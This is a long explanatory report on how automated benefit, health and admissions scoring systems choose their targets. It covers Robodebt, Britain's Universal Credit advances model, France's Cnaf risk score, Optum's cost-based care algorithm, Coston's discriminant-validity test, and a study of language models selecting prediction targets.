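According to Royal Commission passages reprinted by Self Employed Australia, those in charge measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. In 2016 they reported record numbers to the minister and left out the problems their staff had raised. Neither the review count nor the savings figure would have revealed a false debt. Similarly, the American no-change rate can improve when people fail to answer a letter.

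Outside corrections had little effect. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. Human Services recalculated the debts in those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so few people knew about them. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful. The department did not ask for a final version or act on the draft.

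### Courts, refunds and costs

Two Federal Court cases ended the use of averages as the sole basis for debts. The first was Masterton, in which a government lawyer advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September, the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, gave the opinion that averaged income could support a debt only with further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the dates the employer had reported.

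The government settled the second case, Amato, that November, and the court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income that a debt existed. Ministers announced the end of the practice shortly before the settlement became formal. On the day of the announcement, people with such debts began a class action.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, and settled the class action in November. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, compensation was A$112 million, but 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50. The compensation was in effect interest on the refunds, since each person's share depended on how much they had paid and how long the government had held the money. It did not cover distress or other harm. In September 2025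 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced a second settlement for a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

The scheme lost money even before that settlement. In the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, then the minister responsible, read out the Royal Commission's estimates that running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971 million and that the net cost was A$565 million. The difference implies savings of about A$406 million, well under half the savings promised in the Cabinet proposal from the first 866,857 reviews alone, even though the government had since extended the scheme to five more tax years.

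### Findings of corruption

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct in 2015 by intentionally misleading Social Services officials, and that Wilson had done so in 2017 by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services when the scheme began.

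It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. The investigators made their findings on the balance of probabilities, and key admissions made to them cannot be used as evidence in a criminal court. They judged six people's conduct at particular moments, so clearing four of them does not contradict the finding that the scheme was unlawful. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the investigation found that Morrison failed to notice the misleading advice because of shortcomings in the departments.

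The finding about Withnell is the most important one for identifying the scheme's objective. The Cabinet proposal described the scheme as a more efficient way of doing what the department already did, and Withnell misled the officials best placed to correct that description. The proposal's description is therefore weak evidence of what the scheme was built to do.

### The case that ministers and officials made

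Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. Some recipients had received too much. In 2013–14, before Robodebt, the government completed 803,266 compliance reviews of various kinds and raised 103,779 debts worth A$356 million. Finding overpayments was a legitimate aim, and Human Services had more mismatches than it could check by hand.

Morrison also maintains that averaging was an established practice, and says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the anti-corruption investigation confirmed this. The investigation's report traces the practice back more than 30 years, but it describes officers averaging income when a full investigation had failed to establish what a person earned each fortnight. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default, and the computer did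 it without any investigation.

A third argument was that people could correct the figures, so anyone who didn't reply had accepted the risk of an inaccurate result. In 2017, Social Services obtained a legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, on roughly these grounds. That April, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited the report for years. But officials had given the Ombudsman a false account of why the department had dropped its earlier objections. The pilot had also shown that most people would not reply, so officials could hardly treat silence as agreement.

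Some of the designers may have thought the scheme was lawful. Ryman and Britton believed that a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepts that this may be why they did not add a warning about legislation to the Cabinet proposal. But when a colleague drafted a question to the department's lawyers about this point in January 2015, Ryman told her to hold it because "we are very safe based on the policy advice".

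### Overpayments, debts or a budget forecast

The scheme's official purpose was to recover overpayments, but that doesn't explain why Human Services kept the cases with the weakest evidence, or why it continued to use averages after tribunal members had explained what was wrong with them.

"Raising debts" is the best short description of what the system did each day. It turned mismatches into debts unless someone stopped it, and every completed review improved the figures that managers reported. The phrase does not imply that officials wanted false debts, and they may have given little thought to accuracy because nothing they measured depended on it.

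The budget forecast explains the choices of early 2015 better than either. Withnell's reply to Whitecross shows that the promised savings determined who stayed in the scheme, and the Cabinet proposal kept the number of reviews but dropped the explanation of how they would work. The Royal Commission later recommended that the two departments document the assumptions behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department to test. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

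The savings forecast does not fully explain why the scheme continued. Within a few years, Human Services had hired many temporary staff to answer queries, and the savings were clearly never going to reach the promised level. A manager who cared only about the budget might have ended the scheme then. Officials instead kept it going and resisted scrutiny of its legality, probably in part because stopping would have meant admitting that earlier debts were unlawful. Up to the end of 2016, Robodebt is most fairly described as raising as many debts as it could to meet a savings forecast. After that, protecting the government from the consequences seems to have become an aim as well.

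## Fraud and error models for benefits in Britain and France

Robodebt's computer calculated what people owed, whereas the models now in use in Britain and France only choose whose claim an official looks at. Neither of the usual summaries, "it detects fraud" and "it targets the poor", is quite right in either country. The British government has published figures on whom its model picks but keeps the inputs secret, while the French benefits fund has published the inputs and their weights but much less about the people it checks.

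### Advances on Universal Credit

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It used to interview every claimant before paying an advance. Since 2021–22 a machine learning model has scored requests as they arrive and sent the riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them.

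Staff don't see the score. They also receive some low-risk requests picked at random, so they cannot assume that every request they review is suspect. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), people whose requests staff approve after a referral typically wait one day for the money instead of getting it the same day. People who are refused can apply again.

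It is less clear what the model learned to predict. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, gives the output as the "Probability of UC Advance being fraudulent" and says only that the target variable comes from the outcomes of past advances. Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) says the outcome was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, deliberate or not. That would make it a proxy label, since fraud requires intent. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a summary of a report by the government's auditors, says the model was trained on past claims and fraud referrals and flags possible "fraud and error". DWP has withheld its description of the training data, so outsiders can't determine which outcome the model was trained to predict.

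The performance measure is just as loose, because DWP counts a request as confirmed fraud if the model referred it and an official then refused to pay. An official can refuse because the documents don't match, without showing that anyone lied. A wrongful refusal also counts as a success for the model, much as an unanswered letter counts as a successful audit in the American figures.

By this measure the model works. DWP reports that it is 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. (The department says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that it took the same fraction of each. If the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, the ratio could never exceed 2 without reweighting.) But the ratio doesn't measure how often a referral is wrong. If officials would refuse 5% of requests picked at random, they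 refuse about 15% of the model's referrals and pay the other 85%. The evidence supports the claim that the model finds requests officials are more likely to refuse, but not the stronger claim that it detects fraud.

The other sentence hardly tests the British model, because most people who ask for an advance on a means-tested benefit are short of money. It matters which of them the model refers, and DWP's figures break referrals down by age, nationality, illness and whether the claim is from a couple, but not by income.

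### Whom the British model refers

Before those figures came out, DWP released an 11-page internal analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". According to Tech Monitor, DWP had blacked out the findings on how these traits affected selection, so readers could tell that disability made a difference but not whether it made selection more or less likely.

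Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then complained that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

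The fairness assessment came out in July 2025 and covers the year to March 2025. The first ratio in the table is a group's chance of referral divided by that of a comparison group. The second is the share of the group's referrals that ended in refusal, divided by the same share for the comparison group. Multiplying them gives the relative chance that the model refers a request and an official then refuses it.

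| Group | Compared with | Referral | Referral ends in refusal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
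| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The figure of 49 concerns only 0.1% of requests, from people over 66 who qualify through a younger partner or moved from an older benefit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more reliable and more worrying. The model refers them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet their referrals are much less likely to end in refusal. DWP accepts that the model works less well than it should for older claimants and has promised to retrain it.

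DWP counts a result as good if the two ratios move in the same direction. It assessed the result for couples as "good" because both of their ratios are below 1. But the model may well be referring innocent couples for checks more often than innocent single people. Suppose it refers 100 of every 1,000 requests from single claimants, and officials refuse 40% of those. It would then refer 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and officials would refuse only about 8 of those. That leaves 75 needless checks on couples and 60 on single claimants.

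The same sum for people who reported an illness gives about 29 needless checks, against 60 for everyone else. So the published figures don't support the claim that the model singles out ill people for checks, although its referrals of them are less accurate. (A reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.)

The results for nationality are harder to interpret. The model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and officials refuse about the same share of referrals in both groups. This is roughly what one would expect if non-UK nationals' requests contained more of whatever officials refuse, but also if officials were more willing to refuse foreigners, for instance because foreign documents are harder to verify. DWP reasonably adds that fraudsters misstate their circumstances, so the group that looks suspicious on paper may not be the group committing the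 fraud. Even so, honest claimants whose circumstances resemble the false ones may still be referred.

The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, visited DWP and accepted assurances that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). If so, the model differs from the Dutch one, which used citizenship directly. The gap must then arise through other inputs, which could be proxies for nationality or could track real differences between claims. Nobody outside DWP can tell which without the list of inputs.

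Age is the only protected characteristic in the analysis, because too few of the people whom the model referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions to measure race, sex or the others. DWP says nationality is not a protected characteristic, but the Equality Act defines race to include it. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

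### A second British model

In November 2026 DWP was testing another model on a larger task. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the model identifies existing claims for review, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, can find overpayments, underpayments or possible fraud. Whether the new model is designed to find all three depends on its target variable. If it was trained to predict only overpayments, the reviews would serve to recover money rather than to check that payments are accurate.

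A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures but said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to staff who decide on payment, but is hard to reconcile with a transparency record that calls the output a probability of fraud. The same answer listed the reviews among measures meant to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31, so DWP has a reason to prioritise finding overpayments over finding underpayments, whatever the model predicts.

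### The French score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) is the national fund behind France's local benefit offices, which pay family benefits, housing aid and income support to 13.8 million households a month. It gives every household a monthly risk score, and inspectors work from a list ranked from highest score to lowest. The version of the model in use since January 2026 is much better documented than either British model, because Cnaf released the code that month and described the system in *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

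The target variable is an overpayment totalling at least €600 and lasting at least six months. Cnaf trained the model on 12,000 households that it had picked at random and checked, which avoids the problem of selective labels. About 18% of the households had such an overpayment.

Underpayments don't count towards the target. Cnaf's reason is that about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. The six-month minimum is there to leave out mistakes that would sort themselves out. These are sensible reasons for a fund with few inspectors, but they make the score narrower than Cnaf's stated purpose of paying everyone the right amount. (Inspectors do correct underpayments when they find them.)

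The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies a household's odds of a large overpayment by a fixed number for each characteristic. In March 2025 the government began filling in most of the income on claimants' declarations in advance, so the model has one set of numbers for the months before that change and another for the months after it. It will stop using the first set in March 2027.

Under the newer set, a household that earns more than twice the minimum wage and receives under €200 a month in benefits has its odds multiplied by 0.4. For an otherwise similar household with no income and €700 a month in benefits, the multiplier is 1.8. For a third that earns a little under the minimum wage and also receives €700, including more than €250 of the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, the multiplier is 1.8 × 2.6, or about 4.7. The low-paid household's odds are therefore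 about 12 times those of the well-paid one and 2.6 times those of the household with no income.

A child over 19 in the household raises the score, as does a partner who doesn't work. Correcting the pre-filled income can raise it too. The odds rise 2.9-fold for people whose unverified corrections lowered the figure by an average of more than €150 a month in at least two declarations. Minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee describe such corrections as rare and usually wrong, but someone who rightly corrects an employer's mistake also becomes more likely to be checked.

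### Fraud and poverty in the French figures

Cnaf says that these checks look for errors, not fraud, and its figures support this. Of the checks that the score triggered in 2024, when the previous model was still in use, inspectors classed 7% as fraud. Score-triggered checks still produced 26% of all the fraud that the local offices detected. So the score helps to find fraud, but saying that "it detects fraud" misleads people about the other 93% of the checks. Cnaf hasn't always made this distinction clear. In April 2026, it presented the new model in a press pack that also announced €508.8 million of detected fraud.

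The best evidence on the other sentence comes from the 12,000 random checks, which the table breaks down by income. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Income, as a multiple of the minimum wage | Share of households | Share of these with a large overpayment | Share of all large overpayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 15% | 24% |
| Under 0.4 | 12% | 26% | 18% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6% | 23% | 8% |
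| 0.6 to 1 | 16% | 26% | 24% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 11% | 24% | 15% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 7% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 or more | 20% | 4% | 5% |

A model that predicted this target perfectly would still pick very few well-off households. Most of the cases would come from people with some income, up to one and a half times the minimum wage. Their earnings often change from month to month, and their benefits change with them. People with no income have less to declare wrongly, and Cnaf says it would check them more often if it selected households at random or by the size of their benefits. It is therefore more accurate to say that the model targets people on low and changeable incomes than to say that it targets the poor.

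Much of this follows from the choice of target. A household that receives €80 a month can't be overpaid by €600 in six months, no matter how wrong its declaration is, and larger benefits go mostly to people with less money. As with the American tax credit, the operator decided which errors counted before the model was trained.

### What the code settled

In 2023 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and journalists at Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports published analyses of code from older versions of the score. They found that signs of poverty raised the score. Cnaf refused to release the version then in use. In October 2024 La Quadrature and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

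Cnaf published the new model's code on 15 January 2026, five days before it filed a defence of keeping such code secret, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). By February it had still not handed over the 2018 model, which local offices began using in late 2019 and which was still in use when the case began.

The new code and the notes with it show that the model does not use nationality, sex, address, earlier checks or how often someone logs in to the website. Cnaf kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments. It considered disability benefits on that basis, but they dropped out at the statistical stage.

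Leaving a trait out did not make the scores neutral. The campaigners obtained an internal Cnaf study that compared claimants in the top 5% of scores with all claimants, under both the old and new models. Families who receive the allowance for disabled children were over-represented in the top 5%, as were families who receive the allowance for children with an absent parent. One likely reason is that these allowances add to a household's total benefits, which do count towards the score.

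Cnaf replied in court that its own study was not reliable evidence of discrimination. This is partly right, since the top 5% is about 690,000 households and the score led to only 166,000 checks in 2024. La Quadrature answers that an imbalance in the top 5% is very unlikely to vanish among the people inspectors check. That seems right, but it is an inference. Cnaf plans to measure who is over-represented in the checks, which would be better evidence than either side has now.

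The disagreement about poverty is more legal than factual, and code cannot resolve it. French law treats vulnerability due to a person's economic situation as a protected trait, whereas in Britain low income is only a salient one. Cnaf concedes that several inputs reflect poverty but argues that this is unavoidable when benefits depend on income. La Quadrature accepts using such facts to calculate a benefit but not to decide whom to inspect.

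The parties also dispute whether the score amounts to an automated decision, which European privacy law restricts. Inspectors can depart from the list, and they plan home visits partly around travel. But the campaigners quote minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee saying that inspectors check almost all of the cases in the top 1% of scores. According to the same minutes, the committee heard that a court might treat the selection as automated if the score in effect decides it, and that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. La Quadrature du Net wants the case to go to the EU's Court of Justice (*CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

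### After selection

About a third of the checks triggered by the score in 2024 took place on site, and the rest on paper. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports a former inspector's testimony that colleagues commonly called contacts in the police to ask what police files held on the person under review. The former inspector said that during home visits, inspectors might also note the number plates of cars parked outside and ask the police who owned them, to find out whether someone who claimed to live alone, usually a woman, had a partner. This is one person's account, relayed by an opponent of the system, and it may not describe every office. But how inspectors carry out a check, which the code does not show, matters more to a claimant than whether a multiplier is 1.8 or 2.6.

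Several thousand checks a year begin with a police request and don't involve the score. According to La Quadrature, the police need only suspect that someone is wrongly receiving benefits. The group began a separate legal challenge to these exchanges with the police in November 2026.

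## Health costs as a stand-in for health needs, and a test for wrong targets

American hospitals use models similar to the tax and benefits models in the earlier cases, but to pick patients for extra help rather than people for checks. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs. These programs give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with their regular doctor. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

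The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, all insured. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its target variable was the patient's total medical costs over the following year, which served as a proxy label for the need for care.

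### Equal costs and unequal health

At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anemia and kidney failure. These measurements are useful evidence because they depend less on how readily doctors record illnesses than a count of diagnoses does.

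Yet the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the next year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, costs were $5,147 and $4,995.

Both findings can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Suppose care costs $3,000 per condition for white patients and $2,400 for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $12,000, so a model that predicts costs perfectly gives them the same score. If $12,000 is the cut-off, a Black patient with four conditions misses out and an equally ill white patient gets in. In symbols, with *R* for the score, *C* for cost and *H* for the number of conditions:

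E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, since lower past spending already appears in the claims.

Comparing average costs alone would have hidden the problem, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits than white patients but nearly twice as many emergency visits. The study doesn't establish why equally ill Black patients cost less, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black, which suggests that part of the gap arises during appointments.

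### What a different target would change

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract calls this the share of Black patients "receiving additional help", but the figure counts patients whom the hospital put forward automatically, many of whom never enrolled. The simulation also uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no hospital could know in advance.

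The team's retraining experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
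| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the selected group. The new group accounts for about a quarter less of the costs and 41% more of the illness. As with the tax credit audits, the racial makeup of the list depends heavily on the choice among defensible targets.

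The hospital had a reason to predict costs, because the patients came under contracts that, as Government Technology explains, pass some of the financial risk of care to doctors and hospitals. But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home, so even a hospital that cared only about money would have reason to predict avoidable costs instead. None of the three targets measures how much the program would help a patient. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

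Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. At this hospital, 19.2% of the patients who actually enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors' extra information therefore did little to make up for using cost as the target, though doctors elsewhere may have done better.

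### Care models since 2019

Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The company and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. New York's regulators meanwhile told Optum to stop using the product or rebut the study, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

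Some health systems now predict something other than cost, but this evidently does not guarantee equal treatment. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at UC Davis Health in California that predicts whether a patient will need an unplanned hospital stay or an emergency visit within a year. In a test on 114,311 patients, its predictions were too low for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients relative to white patients, and for people in disadvantaged neighborhoods.

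Past spending also remains in wide use. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the public insurance that covers older Americans, and the government pays them according to each member's risk score. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) points out that these scores are based on historical spending, which reflects past disparities in access to care. The scores determine payments to insurers, not which patients receive care, but an insurer may receive too little for members of a group that has historically gone without care.

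### A biased label or a missing input

The UC Davis and Optum models both underrated Black patients. Optum's model predicted its target, cost, accurately but underestimated their health needs. The UC Davis model was inaccurate even on its own target, so a biased label can't fully explain its error. Missing information may be one cause, since the team worried that patients who rarely see a doctor have gaps in their records.

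A breast cancer model shows how a missing input can produce this kind of error. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (2025) tested the effect of removing race and ethnicity from a model that helps decide how often to screen women. The original model predicted about as many advanced cancers among Black women as occurred, while the version without race predicted only 61% as many. The share of Black women with advanced cancer whom the model had rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. Including race improves this model's predictions, but it would have done little for Optum's model, which already predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

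Telling the two faults apart requires a sound measure of the outcome, which employers and universities often lack. Amazon once built a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The usual explanation is that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) suggests that the tool may instead have lacked some job-relevant information correlated with gender, and used gendered words as a substitute.

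They demonstrated the effect with 1,112 applications to a master's program, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct and trained a model to predict them from a numerical summary of each applicant's documents. They then changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the applications. On average, the model rated the male version of an application 0.67 points lower than the female version. The gap almost disappeared when the model had fuller information about applicants, so the cause was probably missing inputs rather than the officers' scores.

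Next they biased the labels on purpose, adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting *b* from women's. The theory predicts a gap in favor of men of

−0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912

where 0.912 measures how strongly the altered documents signal gender. The observed gaps matched this almost perfectly. At a *b* of about 0.37, the two effects cancel out. An auditor who changed the names and pronouns would then find no bias in a model that had both faults.

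### How Coston's test works

Researchers have also looked for ways to catch a wrong target before anyone uses the model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check because it is reliable and easy to measure. Whether it passes depends on the check, since comparing the health of patients with equal scores exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a measure of how much groups' data differ under each candidate target. Among high-risk patients, the measure showed a clear difference between Black and white patients when the target was total cost, and no significant difference when the target was chronic conditions.

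The test that Coston proposed in January 2026 concerns discriminant validity, a term from psychology. A questionnaire for depression has discriminant validity with respect to anxiety if it doesn't merely pick up anxiety. For a predictive model, Coston asks whether the score predicts permitted outcomes better than a forbidden one. The forbidden outcome can be a trait, such as race, or some other result that the model is not supposed to predict. The test has four steps:

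1. Calibrate the score separately for each outcome. This means using a separate set of cases to turn the score into a probability of passing an exam, for example, and into another probability of being white.
2. Compute the loss for each person and outcome. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a confident mistake costs the most.
3. Compare the losses. With one permitted outcome, subtract its loss from the forbidden outcome's loss. With several, rank all the losses for each person from smallest to largest.
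4. Test whether the forbidden outcome has larger losses than chance would explain. If so, the model passes.

Suppose a white law student gets good first-year grades and good overall grades, and passes the bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. The calibrated probabilities of these results are 60%, 62% and 90%, and the probability that the student is white is 95%. The losses are 0.51, 0.48, 0.11 and 0.05, so race is the best-predicted outcome and ranks first. With three permitted outcomes, the average rank of race would be 2.5 if the model predicted all four outcomes equally well. The model passes only if the average is clearly above 2.5.

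### The law school example

Coston applied the test to records from the Law School Admission Council. The basic model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year law grades would be above the median. Coston also trained two models with a fairness method designed to remove information about race or gender. The table shows how the scores from two of the models correlate with each outcome.

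| Model | First-year grades | Overall grades | Bar exam | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.224 | 0.271 | 0.295 | 0.392 | 0.004 |
| Trained to hide race | 0.163 | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.099 | −0.012 |

The basic model passed the test for gender but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of the students. The model trained to hide race did not pass for race either, even though its scores correlated less with race than with any measure of success.

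Failing the test is formally inconclusive, because the test limits the chance that a bad model passes to 5% but doesn't limit the chance that a good model fails. Suppose 20 of 100 models are bad because they predict race at least as well as success, and 19 of them fail. If the sample is so small that half of the 80 good models also fail, 40 of the 59 failures are good models. Coston advises collecting more data and, if the model still doesn't pass, reconsidering what it should predict. In the law school case, more data would probably not help, because the p-values for race were close to 1, which means the losses were clearly lower for race than for success.

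Coston credits calibration for the result of the model trained to hide race. Without calibration, both this model and the basic one would have passed the test for race. Their raw scores centered on 50%, while 93% of the students were white, so the scores looked like poor predictions of race. Calibration shifts the scores to the right level and recovers whatever information about race they still contain.

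However, that shift may also make the test too hard to pass. If the score were a random number, calibration would give every student a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median grades. The average loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so even a random score would fail. Coston intends calibration to remove the effects of unequal base rates, but it doesn't seem to do so fully.

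Measures without this problem still raise concerns about the basic model. It scores a randomly chosen white student higher than a randomly chosen non-white student 89% of the time. It scores a random student with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time.

The correlations can also mislead, because a trait that 93% of people share can't correlate strongly with most scores. Dividing each correlation by the standard deviation of the outcome gives the gap between the two groups' average scores. In the basic model, the gap is 1.54 standard deviations between white and non-white students, and 0.45 between students with better and worse first-year grades. In the model trained to hide race, the gaps are 0.39 and 0.33. The fairness method removed most of the racial gap but left it slightly larger than the gap by grades, which the model was meant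 to predict. This supports Coston's doubts about the model, though less strongly than a p-value near 1 suggests.

### What the test cannot detect

Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being Black and being under 25. COMPAS did not pass the test for either. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025, so a slightly different sample might have changed the result. For age, it was close to 1. Unequal base rates may have contributed to the age result, since young defendants were a minority.

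Even a pass would have meant little, because arrests are a skewed measure of crime. A model can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race and still predict reoffending poorly. The data also have a selective labels problem, since they cover only defendants who had the chance to reoffend.

Another limit is that a test with race as the forbidden outcome isn't designed to find the problem with Optum's model, which gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. The model's scores were nearly unrelated to race, with an average percentile of 52 for Black patients and 50 for white patients, so it was not predicting race in place of need. An auditor would do better to treat high cost as the forbidden outcome and serious illness as the permitted one. Defining both to cover the same share of patients would avoid the problem with base rates. But the auditor would first have to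 suspect that cost was the wrong target.

### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code for predictive models, so the language model may choose the target. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favor.

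Zhang and Coston tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one part of the problem, the effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes. When staff at a child-welfare hotline forward a report about a child, the family may receive services that prevent another report. A model trained on all the records will then rate similar children as low-risk, although the staff need to know what would happen without help. One remedy is to train only on cases where nobody intervened, provided that the records include the information behind the original decisions.

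Each language model received a description of the task, a list of variables and ten rows of data. The table shows how often the code used the outcome without intervention as its target.

| Models and instructions | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six older models, told how decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
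| Five newer models, told how decisions affect outcomes | 100% | 99% | 99% |

A plain description of the setting was enough for the newer models. Their high score without guidance on the job training dataset may partly reflect familiarity, because researchers have long used it to study the effects of past decisions.

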